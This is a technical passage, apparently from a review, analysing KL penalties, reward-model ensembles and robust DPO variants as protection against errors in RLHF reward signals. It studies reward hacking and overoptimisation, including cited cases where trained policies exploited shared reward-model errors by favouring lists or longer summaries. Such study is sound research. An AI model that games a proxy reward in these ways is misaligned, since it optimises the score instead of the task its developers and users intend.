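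Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the duality to any convex penalty. They proved that a policy trained with the penalty is also optimal, without any penalty, for the worst-case reward. This result, which they call striking, is weaker than it sounds because other policies can be optimal for that reward too. In the three-response example, the worst-case reward is 1.28 for every response, so every policy is optimal for it, including the reference. The same happens in their sequential problems. With an entropy penalty, the worst-case reward for an action is the value of the current state minus the discounted expected value of the next one. The expected discounted sum of these rewards is the value of the starting state under every policy, because the other terms cancel. The trained policy differs from the others in having the highest guaranteed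 reward, but its optimality for the worst-case reward doesn't show this.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) combined these results in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. They worked out the set of protected rewards for a KL penalty with any reference policy, including the constraint E_ref[exp(D/β)] ≤ 1, and stated the guarantee that the policy's average under every reward in the set is at least the value of the penalised objective. They did the same for a wider family of divergences, some of which let the optimal policy give an action zero probability. Indifference can then fail, because the worst change to the rewards may leave the actions with unequal values. In one of their examples, two actions have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the policy always takes the better one, and the worst change leaves them worth 1.05 and 0.95. This problem doesn't arise in RLHF, because with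 a KL penalty and finite rewards the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference allows.

They illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent earns 5 for reaching a reward pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. They trained the agent at three penalty strengths, with a reference policy that moves in all four directions equally often. In the square beside the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. With a strong penalty these changes are large, and the agent often takes other routes. With a weak penalty they are small, and the agent heads almost straight for the pill. The adversary can lower the reward for any move by at most β ln 4, or about 1.39β, because each move has a reference probability of one quarter.

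Brekelmans and colleagues calculated these changes from the trained policies using the formula β log(π/π_ref). They also checked that all four moves in each square had the same value after the change, which confirms that training had reached the optimum. The grid world illustrates the theory but doesn't test how the agents perform when the reward is wrong.

### Whether a stronger penalty gives more protection

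Eysenbach and Levine concluded in an appendix, to their surprise, that a larger entropy bonus protects against fewer rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues concluded that a larger KL penalty protects against more. When the reference is uniform over n actions, entropy equals ln n minus the KL divergence from the reference. The two objectives therefore choose the same policy and differ only by the constant β ln n, which accounts for the entire disagreement.

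Without a reference policy, the adversary must keep the sum of exp(D/β) over all actions at or below 1, where D is the amount by which it lowers an action's reward. No term can exceed 1, so the adversary can only raise rewards, and the original reward isn't in the set. If it raises the rewards of three actions equally, each must rise by at least 1.10 at β = 1 and 2.20 at β = 2, so the set shrinks as β grows. With a uniform reference policy, the average of exp(D/β) must be at most 1, instead of the sum. The original reward is then in the set, some rewards can fall, and the set grows with β.

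Both calculations are correct, but they give different guarantees. The entropy objective adds a bonus to the average reward, so it guarantees more than the policy earns under the original reward, and this guarantee can hold only for rewards that have been raised. The KL version subtracts a penalty instead. It is more useful because people usually worry that the true reward is lower than the estimate.

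A larger set still gives a weaker guarantee. In the three-response example, the guaranteed average falls from 1.28 at β = 1 to 0.95 at β = 2 and 0.79 at β = 5. As β grows without limit, it approaches 0.70, the average reward under the reference policy. Eysenbach and Levine similarly warn that a policy robust to everything may have to do nothing.

Whether a higher β helps depends on the actual error in the reward. If the three rewards are correct, the policy trained at β = 0.5 has an expected reward of 2.83, compared with 1.98 at β = 1. If the third response's true reward is 0 instead of 3, the expected true reward is 0.07 at β = 0.5, 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.42 at β = 5. The reference policy's is 0.40, so even β = 5 improves on it by only 0.02.

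### A floor under the true reward

In alignment terms, r is a proxy, the score that a reward model gives, and the error e(y) is the amount by which that score exceeds the true reward. An actual error need not satisfy the adversary's constraint. But if we subtract the constant β log E_ref[exp(e/β)] from it, the result always does, and so it can cost the policy at most β KL(π || π_ref). Therefore

E_π[true reward] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) − β log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

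The guarantee of Brekelmans and colleagues covers the errors for which the last term is zero or negative. In general, the last term depends on the errors, the reference and β, but not on the policy. At a fixed β, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective therefore also has the highest floor of this kind, even if the errors are unknown. This argument for the penalty goes further than the usual informal one, that the policy might exploit the reward model. However, it requires the exponential average of the error to be finite, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a KL penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails.

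The judge that overrates rare bad outputs is a good test case. It scores the 1% of the reference's outputs that are bad as +1 instead of −1, so its error is 2 on those outputs and 0 on the rest. The reference's average true reward is −0.01.

| β | Share of bad outputs | Judge's reward minus penalty | Error term | Floor | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.017 | 0.062 | −0.045 | −0.027 |
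| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.031 | 0.215 | −0.184 | −0.069 |
| 0.25 | 35.5% | 0.107 | 0.857 | −0.750 | −0.355 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.540 | 1.539 | −1.000 | −0.996 |

The floor holds in every row. At β = 0.1 it is almost exact, but its value is −1, the lowest reward any output can have. Training had raised the floor as far as it could for that β, and the result was still almost the worst possible. Comparing floors at different values of β requires the error term, which a developer doesn't know.

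Nor does the coefficient in the bound have to be the β used in training. The inequality holds for any positive number b in its place, and the best b makes

b KL(π || π_ref) + b log E_ref[exp(e/b)]

as small as possible. This is Hu and Hong's formula again, with the reference as the nominal distribution, the error as the loss and the policy's own divergence as the radius. The tightest floor is thus the proxy reward minus the largest average error that any policy could have at the same KL distance from the reference. For the judge at β = 1, the best b is 2, which lifts the floor from −0.045 to the true reward of −0.027. An adversary who chooses the rewards and one who chooses the distribution give the same answer here, provided that b is set after training from the errors and the divergence.

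*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler bound for when only the range of the errors is known. If the error always lies in an interval of width M, its average under the policy differs from its average under the base model by at most M√(KL/2). The bound covers changes to the weights, selection among samples and edits to the prompt, as long as one limits the KL divergence of the outputs and not just the number of words changed in the prompt.

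This bound is useless from 2 nats upward, where it is at least M, because the average error can never change by more than M anyway. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats for their style tasks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that the bound can be loose and doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a ceiling to go with the floor. The gain in true reward is at most the gain in proxy reward minus another exponential average of the error, taken under the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. This holds because a policy trained on the proxy can't achieve a higher true reward minus penalty than that optimal policy. Mroueh uses the ceiling to explain why true reward falls when a policy optimises a proxy too hard. However, a lower ceiling doesn't force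 the true reward down, and the ceiling can be far too high to explain the fall. For the judge at β = 0.1, it allows a true reward of up to 0.45, while the actual true reward is close to −1.

### What the penalty does not protect against

The protected set depends only on β and the reference policy, not on anything known about the reward model. At β = 0.1 and a divergence of 10 nats, the adversary can lower the average reward by one unit, whether the reward model's typical error is 0.1 or 5. Doubling the reward model's training data improves the proxy, but the set around it stays the same size unless β changes.

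Human ratings of a sample of the reference model's responses may not give a reliable estimate of the error term, because rare, large errors dominate an exponential average and a small sample can miss them. With the judge above, a sample of 50 responses contains no bad output about 60% of the time. The estimated error term would then be 0, when its true value at β = 0.1 is 1.54.

Other methods build the set from evidence about the reward, for example by starting from an explicit distribution over rewards, as Hahami and colleagues do. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a correlation instead. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation c under the reference policy, and train against the worst reward that fits. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the gain over the reference is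 then at least

c z − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − z²),

where z is the policy's gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, and χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the reference.

In the three-response example, this guarantees that the policy trained at β = 1 beats the reference if the correlation c is above about 0.39. The policy trained at β = 0.5 needs a correlation above 0.50, because it has moved further from the reference. A correlation is easier to estimate from a sample than an exponential average, although the sample can still miss rare errors. Liu and colleagues also note that nothing limits the adversary in places the reference never visits. In five RL environments, their method achieved higher worst-case reward than an earlier chi-squared penalty.

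The adversary may lower some rewards only by raising others, so the set excludes some of the errors that matter most. An error that overrates some responses and underrates none is outside the set at every β. The judge's error is of this kind, and so is the harmless error of overrating every response by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged.

The set also contains errors that make training harmful. Suppose the first of the three responses is really worth 100 instead of 0. The constraint permits this because it lets the adversary raise rewards without limit. The policy trained at β = 1 then earns 15.9, which is above the guaranteed 1.28, but the reference would have earned 50.7. Liu and colleagues count it as reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference, and this can happen while the guarantee of Brekelmans and colleagues holds.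 Even under the adversary's worst reward, every response is worth 1.28, so the trained policy earns no more than the reference.

A guarantee about improvement has to measure both the proxy and the error relative to their averages under the reference, written here as r̄ and ē. For the optimal policy, the gain in true reward over the reference is then at least

β log E_ref[exp((r − r̄)/β)] − β log E_ref[exp((e − ē)/β)].

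Training is therefore certain to help if, by this exponential measure, the proxy varies more than the error does. If both are normally distributed, the error only needs to have the smaller variance. If the error is also independent of the true reward, the guaranteed gain is exactly half the actual gain. But this guarantee depends on assumptions about the errors that the penalty can't ensure.

Brekelmans and colleagues mention learning from human preferences as an application where the adversarial interpretation is particularly relevant. The language-model papers of 2025 and 2026 seem to use related results instead, such as the bounded-error inequality or the implicit-reward identity. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the penalty another purpose, which applies even when the reward contains no errors. If several policies earn the same reward, the penalty breaks the tie by selecting the one closest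 to the base model. For example, if two correct answers both score 1 and the base model gives one of them three times as often as the other, the trained model keeps that ratio. The 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still lists the conditions under which optimising a proxy remains safe among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

### Errors in the reward and changes in preference

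The floor is hardest to apply when the reward comes from preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model determines the rewards for a prompt only up to an additive constant, and the protected set depends on that constant.

In the stressed employee example, with a 50/50 reference and β = 1, the annotators' reward is 2.20 for sympathy and 0 for practical help, and the users' reward is the reverse. The error is then 2.20 on sympathy and −2.20 on practical help, and the average of exp(e/β) is 4.56, which puts the users' reward well outside the set. Adding 2.20 to both of the users' rewards doesn't change their choices, but the error becomes 0 and −4.39, the average falls to 0.51, and the users' reward is now inside the set. Adding a large enough constant can bring any preferences inside the set, so we can't use membership to tell whose preferences the penalty protects.

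The difference in reward between the policy and the reference doesn't depend on the constant, but here the policy does worse. It gives sympathy 90% of the time, and its average reward on the users' original scale is 0.22, compared with 1.10 for the reference. This loss of 0.88 is within the guarantee's limit of 1.01. Raising β to 2 reduces the actual loss to 0.55. No value of β makes the policy favour the practical answer, because the penalty only pulls the policy towards the reference, which favours neither answer.

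## KL ambiguity sets around an uncertain reward model

The KL penalty guards against the same set of reward errors however accurate the reward model is. Training several reward models on the same comparisons gives some evidence of where the errors lie, because the models agree on some responses and disagree on others. Hahami and colleagues use this evidence in what they call a distributional reward model, which gives each response a distribution of possible rewards, p(r|x, y), instead of a single score. An ensemble of ten reward models puts a tenth of the probability on each model's score. A single network can also supply the distribution by outputting a mean and a spread for each response, as in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025).

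### From a distribution to one number

RLHF still needs one reward per response. Hahami and colleagues let an adversary replace p with another distribution Q that makes the expected reward low, at a price of c per unit of KL divergence from p:

r_c(x, y) = smallest over Q of { E_Q[r] + c KL(Q || p) }.

This is the fixed-price problem from the DPO losses again, with −r in the place of the loss and c in the place of τ. The adversary's best choice is therefore p tilted by exp(−r/c), and the effective reward is

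r_c(x, y) = −c log E_p[exp(−r/c)].

Training then maximises the standard RLHF objective with only the reward changed, to r_c, giving E_π[r_c(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref). The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r_c(x, y)/β).

Economists and financial mathematicians call r_c the entropic risk measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payment that a person with an exponential utility function would value as much as the gamble.

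### Three ensemble rules in one formula

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from r_c. It approaches the mean as c grows, because the penalty keeps the adversary close to p, and the minimum as c approaches zero, because the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, r_c is exactly the mean minus variance/(2c), so λ equals 1/(2c).

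Suppose eight of ten models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. The formula in the last column of the table, c log E_p[exp(r/c)], has the opposite signs and comes from a Bayesian argument.

| Price c | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Gaussian formula | Optimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 20% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
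| 5 | 36% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | −1.20 | −1.36 | 1.89 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −1.60 | −3.92 | 1.94 |
| towards 0 | 100% | −2.00 | falls without limit | 2.00 |

A minority of models can keep the effective reward low. If a share s of the ensemble gives the lowest score, the effective reward can't exceed that score by more than c log(1/s). At c = 1, the two lowest-scoring models therefore keep the response's effective reward below −0.39, however highly the other eight score it.

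As c falls, the Gaussian formula is at first too lenient, because it ignores the skew towards low scores, and then far too harsh. Below c = 0.4 it gives a reward lower than any model's score, which no reweighting of the ensemble could produce. It can also lower the reward when models raise their scores. At c = 0.25, if the eight favourable models raise their scores from 2 to 3, the Gaussian reward drops from −3.92 to −6, while the exact one hardly changes. Hahami and colleagues suggest correcting for skew with further terms of the series that begins with the mean and the variance, but for these ten scores the series does not converge at c = 1.

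They nonetheless recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution from a few scores. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. The exact formula is too high on average when computed from a small sample, because the sample tends to miss the lowest rewards. But it never falls below the lowest score in the ensemble, which seems more important when c is small.

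### One adversary per response

In this set-up, the adversary chooses separately for each response and may give more weight to different models each time. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) had already applied the same risk measure to whole reward functions. It averages the policy's reward under each candidate reward function, and training gives the most weight to the functions with the lowest averages.

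The two versions can assign different values to a policy that hedges between responses. Suppose five models score sympathy at 2 and practical help at −2, and another five do the reverse. A policy that gives each answer half the time has an expected reward of 0 under every model, so an adversary who must choose among whole models can't lower it. An adversary who chooses separately for each response gives both answers an effective reward of −1.33 at c = 1, so every mixture of them also gets −1.33. The response-by-response formula is easier to use because it yields a score for each response, but it ignores the benefit of balancing one model's scores against another's. For any policy, it is at least as pessimistic as the version that uses whole reward functions.

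### Why the Bayesian formula is optimistic

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the RLHF objective as an approximate form of Bayesian updating. If the rewards are shifted so that the highest possible one is zero, we can assume that a response with reward r succeeds with probability exp(r/β). The reference policy gives each response its prior probability. If we learn only that the response succeeded, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by exp(r/β) and normalises the results, and the posterior is the optimal RLHF policy.

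When the reward is uncertain, the probability of success becomes an average, E_p[exp(r/β)]. Hahami and colleagues set this average equal to the usual tilt and obtain an effective reward of β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward. At β = 1, the disputed response succeeds with probability 1 if the eight models are right and 0.018 if the two are right, which averages to 0.80. A response with a certain reward of 1.2 would succeed with probability 0.45.

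The sign changes because the assumed success is also evidence about the reward. In the example, it raises the probability that the eight models are right from 80% to 99.5%. The same calculation therefore shifts the policy towards better responses and the beliefs about each response towards higher rewards. But the policy determines only which response is written and cannot change how good that response is. The Bayesian formula is the maximum over Q of E_Q[r] − β KL(Q || p). The robust formula adds the KL term instead of subtracting it because the adversary minimises.

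The choice of sign strongly affects the policy. Suppose the reference policy is split evenly between the disputed response and one that all ten reward models score at 1, and both coefficients equal 1. A policy trained on the mean score gives the disputed response 55% of the time, compared with 19% under the robust formula and 69% under the optimistic one.

Optimism is useful when trying an uncertain option reveals its value. O'Donoghue (2018) used a risk-seeking exponential utility to make an agent explore efficiently in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) gives an example in which the optimistic formula directs the agent to the uncertain option more often, which resolves the uncertainty. In ordinary RLHF the reward model stays fixed and nobody labels the new responses, so optimism only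 draws the policy towards responses on which the models disagree. Optimism would make more sense where people keep comparing the current policy's output, as they did in Ziegler and colleagues' online runs.

### What ensembles have achieved

The paper by Hahami and colleagues contains no experiments, so the evidence comes from tests of the older rules. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "true" judge and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, in some runs with 25% of the labels reversed. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seed. To optimise against the ensemble without RL, they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest ensemble score. All three rules achieved a higher true score than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels,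 the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained language models from scratch with five different seeds, so that the reward models built on them would differ more than separately fine-tuned copies of one model. On a summarisation task, the best of many samples beat the SFT model's output 90% of the time with such an ensemble and the mean rule, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of fine-tuned copies and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rules for combining rewards differed little, but the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was worse overall.

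The mean has probably performed well because the spread of an ensemble is a poor measure of uncertainty about the true reward. If the models' errors are independent and average zero, the mean of n models has 1/n of the variance of a single one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that a policy trained on this mean approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward at a rate of 1/√n. The robust reward does not converge to the true reward in this case. With normally distributed scores, it stays too low by variance/(2c) however many models the developer adds, so it penalises responses that are hard to score even when their average score is accurate.

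If the models share an error, the spread of their scores understates the uncertainty. When all ten models score a bad response at 2, its effective reward is 2 at every c. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. On a dialogue task, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50% after RL, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In one summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. In another, training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. Every model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so no way of combining the scores could have prevented them.

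Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error common to all the models, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. They also compared the rules on school mathematics problems, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. The mean selected a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so on 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The five models together did better than single models by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The test could have missed a modest advantage for pessimism, because it was small and the language model solved few of the problems.

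Measurements of language models used as judges suggest that shared errors are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would carry as much information as fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

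Calibration, the agreement between stated and actual uncertainty, is a separate problem. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble with two other methods of estimating reward uncertainty. No method was consistently best, and the size and starting point of the underlying model mattered more than the method. The larger models tended to be more overconfident. Calibration errors were small for the two models examined in detail, but the comparison used a standard benchmark and did not include RL. RL can move the policy towards responses on which all the reward models are wrong in the same direction.

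The scores of the models in an ensemble also need a common zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. If one model's scores lie 10 points below the others', the minimum is always that model's score and the other models have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this with a small training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same correction and notes that developers often overlook it.

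### Should the adversary's price equal β?

In the Bayesian derivation, β and c must be equal because one tilt by exp(r/β) acts on both the responses and the beliefs about their rewards. O'Donoghue likewise derives a policy whose temperature equals its risk-seeking parameter. The robust derivation doesn't require β and c to be equal, because they weight different divergences. Hahami and colleagues set c = β for simplicity, which leaves developers one less setting to tune, and mention a fixed ratio between the two as an alternative.

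A fixed ratio has the advantage of accounting for the reward scale. If every score in the example doubles and c stays at 1, the effective reward falls from −0.46 to −2.39, more than five times as far below zero. If c and β double along with the scores, the policy does not change. However, this argument supports any constant ratio, not specifically a ratio of one.

Setting c equal to β also makes the adversary very strong at the values of β that developers use. With five models and c = 0.01, the exact effective reward is never more than 0.016 above the minimum. Coste and colleagues came close to testing the tied formula when they ran PPO, a standard RL algorithm, with the minimum rule and β = 0.01. This prevented overoptimisation without a notable loss of performance. By contrast, if four models agree and the fifth scores a response more than 0.1 lower, the Gaussian version at c = 0.01 gives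 a reward below every model's score.

Developers also change β for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reward model. If c is tied to β and a controller adjusts β during training to hit a KL target, each adjustment changes the effective reward of every disputed response. A separate c can stay fixed, and it can also correct for a poorly calibrated ensemble. If the ensemble's standard deviation is half what it should be, its variance is a quarter of what it should be, and dividing c by four restores the Gaussian penalty. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the freely chosen λ in Coste and colleagues' variance penalty may have made such a correction.

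The coefficients c and β can partly replace each other. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that a policy trained on a sufficiently pessimistic reward model in principle needs no further regularisation. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, however, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it when β was zero. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and performed significantly worse as a result. Some KL penalty will probably remain useful wherever the reward models share errors. If they all overrate lists, no value of c lowers the score of a list, but a higher β keeps the policy closer to a reference policy that writes fewer lists.

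## Shifted preferences and wrong labels call for opposite reweightings

KLDPO, from Xu and colleagues, and Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, both put a KL set around the dataset of comparisons, and both groups call the result distributionally robust DPO. But KLDPO raises the weight of the pairs that the model gets wrong, while Dr. DPO lowers it. Xu and colleagues call the Dr. DPO paper the most closely related work and say that it deals with corrupted and noisy data, while their own method deals with preference shift. These different purposes correspond to opposite signs in the exponent.

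### The two gradients

With ℓ for the DPO loss of a pair, and leaving out constants, the two training losses are

KLDPO: τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)]

Dr. DPO: −β′ log E[exp(−ℓ/β′)].

The temperature β′ is separate from the KL coefficient β. Putting −β′ in the place of τ turns the KLDPO loss into the Dr. DPO loss. When we differentiate, the factor outside the logarithm cancels the one that comes down from the exponent, which leaves

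KLDPO: E[exp(ℓ/τ) ∇ℓ] / E[exp(ℓ/τ)]

Dr. DPO: E[exp(−ℓ/β′) ∇ℓ] / E[exp(−ℓ/β′)].

The gradients of Dr. DPO and KLDPO are both weighted averages of the ordinary DPO gradients. Since ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 weights each pair in proportion to that probability, while KLDPO at τ = 1 weights it in proportion to its reciprocal.

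The table applies both reweightings to the earlier example with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.3. The last three columns give each pair's share of the total push on the reward margins, and also include the factor that DPO applies, which is one minus the probability of the recorded choice.

| Loss | Probability of recorded choice | KLDPO weight | Dr. DPO weight | Push, plain DPO | Push, KLDPO | Push, Dr. DPO |
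|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 8% | 40% | 5% | 1% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 33% | 15% | 3% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 14% | 22% | 29% | 10% | 40% |
| 2.3 | 10% | 69% | 4% | 51% | 86% | 15% |

The hardest pair gets 69% of the weight under KLDPO and 4% under Dr. DPO. Plain DPO already concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly. KLDPO strengthens this tendency, while Dr. DPO counteracts it, so the pairs the model is undecided about have the most effect under Dr. DPO.

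### A best case under the name of a worst case

Dr. DPO's formula uses the distribution in the KL set with the highest expected log-likelihood, log σ(M), where M is the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser. Because the loss is minus the log-likelihood, this distribution has the lowest expected loss in the set. Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that Dr. DPO optimises against worst-case pairwise scenarios.

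In a toy example from Wu and colleagues, a correctly labelled pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair has −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, their weights are about 2 and 0 respectively, and the total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2. They describe these weights as "also qualifying as a worst-case distribution", but an adversary would put all the weight on the flipped pair and raise the total loss to 2.0.

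The same error affects their theorem, which states that the Dr. DPO loss, plus a finite-sample term, is an upper bound on the loss under every distribution in the set. The proof takes the maximum of the log-likelihood and treats it as a loss. For the four pairs, the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is 0.58, which is lower than the mean loss of 0.85 on the unweighted dataset, even though that dataset belongs to every KL set around itself. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) puts both methods in one notation and describes Dr. DPO as a soft minimum, not a worst-case risk.

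Dr. DPO therefore has the same optimistic form as the RLHF tilt, with comparisons in place of responses and log-likelihood in place of reward. An RLHF policy can generate the responses that its tilt favours, but fitting a label more closely doesn't affect whether the label is correct. Dr. DPO in effect treats a label's high likelihood under the model as evidence that the label is correct, which is reasonable only if the model has learned mostly from correct labels.

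### Effects on a divided population

A formula in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows what the weights do to the trained policy. Suppose a share q of the labels on a pair favour y₁, and training gives weight w₁ to those labels and w₂ to the others. The best margin between the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ is then

M = ln(q/(1 − q)) + ln(w₁/w₂).

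A label against y₁ has a loss that is higher by exactly M, so ln(w₁/w₂) is −M/τ under KLDPO and M/β′ under Dr. DPO. Solving for M gives

KLDPO: M = ln(q/(1 − q)) / (1 + 1/τ)

Dr. DPO: M = ln(q/(1 − q)) / (1 − 1/β′), for β′ above 1.

In the stressed employee example, annotators favour sympathy nine to one, β = 1 and the reference is 50/50. The policy's odds in favour of sympathy are as follows.

| Temperature (τ or β′) | KLDPO | Dr. DPO |
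|---|---|---|
| very large | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 5 | 6.2 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.3 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | no limit |

The margin is β times a difference of log-ratios, so plain DPO gives exactly the same policies as KLDPO if we multiply β by 1 + 1/τ, and the same policies as Dr. DPO if we multiply it by 1 − 1/β′. KLDPO at τ = 1 is equivalent to doubling β, and Dr. DPO at β′ = 2 to halving it. The emotion runs of Xu and colleagues, with β = 0.1 and τ from 0.5 to 1, would correspond to plain DPO with β between 0.2 and 0.3. For this equivalence to hold, the data must contain both labels for each pair in their true proportions, and the policy must be able to fit every pair separately. With one label per pair and a limited number of training steps, the weights also determine which pairs the model learns from.

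At β′ = 1, the default that Wu and colleagues recommend, the Dr. DPO loss is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the model gives to the recorded choices. If a share ε of the labels flip at random, that average changes from A to ε + (1 − 2ε)A, apart from sampling error. The new average increases with A as long as ε is below one half, so the flips don't change which policy minimises the loss.

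The drawback is that the best policy no longer reflects how divided people are. It always gives the majority answer, whether the split is 90 to 10 or 60 to 40.

### A minority view or a wrong label

The earlier example has 1,000 questions about stress, with 900 labels for sympathy and 100 for practical help. A tenth of the annotators could really want practical help, or all of them could prefer sympathy and a tenth of the labels could be mistakes. The labels are the same in both cases, and so are the losses of any given model.

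No rule based on the loss alone can be right both when preferences shift and when labels are wrong. If the minority view is real and most future users share it, KLDPO at τ = 1 gives them the practical answer a quarter of the time, and Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 almost never does. If the 100 labels are mistakes, every practical answer is an error, and KLDPO makes that error a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth for plain DPO.

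A few wrong labels can receive most of the worst-case weight. Suppose 990 correctly labelled pairs each have a loss of 0.3 and ten wrongly labelled pairs each have a loss of 5. KLDPO gives the ten pairs 53% of the weight at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.5, while Dr. DPO gives them less than 0.01% at β′ = 1. Unless the model memorises the wrong labels, their share under KLDPO grows as the model improves, because a model that predicts the annotators' preferences well has its largest losses on the pairs they mislabelled.

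Dr. DPO has the opposite weakness. It weights all pairs equally at the start of training, but the model soon learns the most common pattern in the labels, and pairs that contradict it lose weight. This reduces the effect of wrong labels when the pattern is correct, but if the pattern reflects a bias, the pairs that lose weight are the ones that could correct it.

### Random label flips

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's HH dialogues with the open language model Pythia-2.8B, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in up to 40% of the training pairs. They kept β at 0.1 and β′ at 1. Accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs on which the implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher. GPT-4 again judges the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. The rival method rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate.

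| Measure | Flipped labels | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy | 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy | 30% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Win rate | 0% | 54.4% | 52.2% | 56.7% |
| Win rate | 40% | 49.0% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise level. A change in the effective β can't fully explain this, because rescaling all the margins doesn't alter which response ranks higher. Wu and colleagues also found an improvement at every β they tried. More likely, much of plain DPO's limited training goes toward fitting flipped pairs.

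Dr. DPO's advantage was 2.6 points without added flips and 3.6 points with 40% added flips. Wu and colleagues infer that the original dataset contains wrong labels. This is plausible, but the same gain would appear if Dr. DPO simply learned faster, and they do report faster convergence.

The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's rose by five points when 40% of the labels were made wrong, while its accuracy fell by seven points. In a second evaluation at a different sampling temperature, its win rate rose less, from 53.6% to 56.7%. Corrupted labels are unlikely to improve a model's answers, so the size of Dr. DPO's gain over DPO in win rate is uncertain.

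*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), from another group, also reports a clear advantage for Dr. DPO under random flips. In one set of runs, as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell from 85.4% to 69.8%, while Dr. DPO's fell from 88.2% to 81.6%.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Real labelling errors are often systematic. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu et al., 2026) lists inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and adversarial feedback among the sources of wrong labels, and each can bias many labels in the same direction. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a test in which labels were flipped according to response length, so that they favoured shorter responses. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO.

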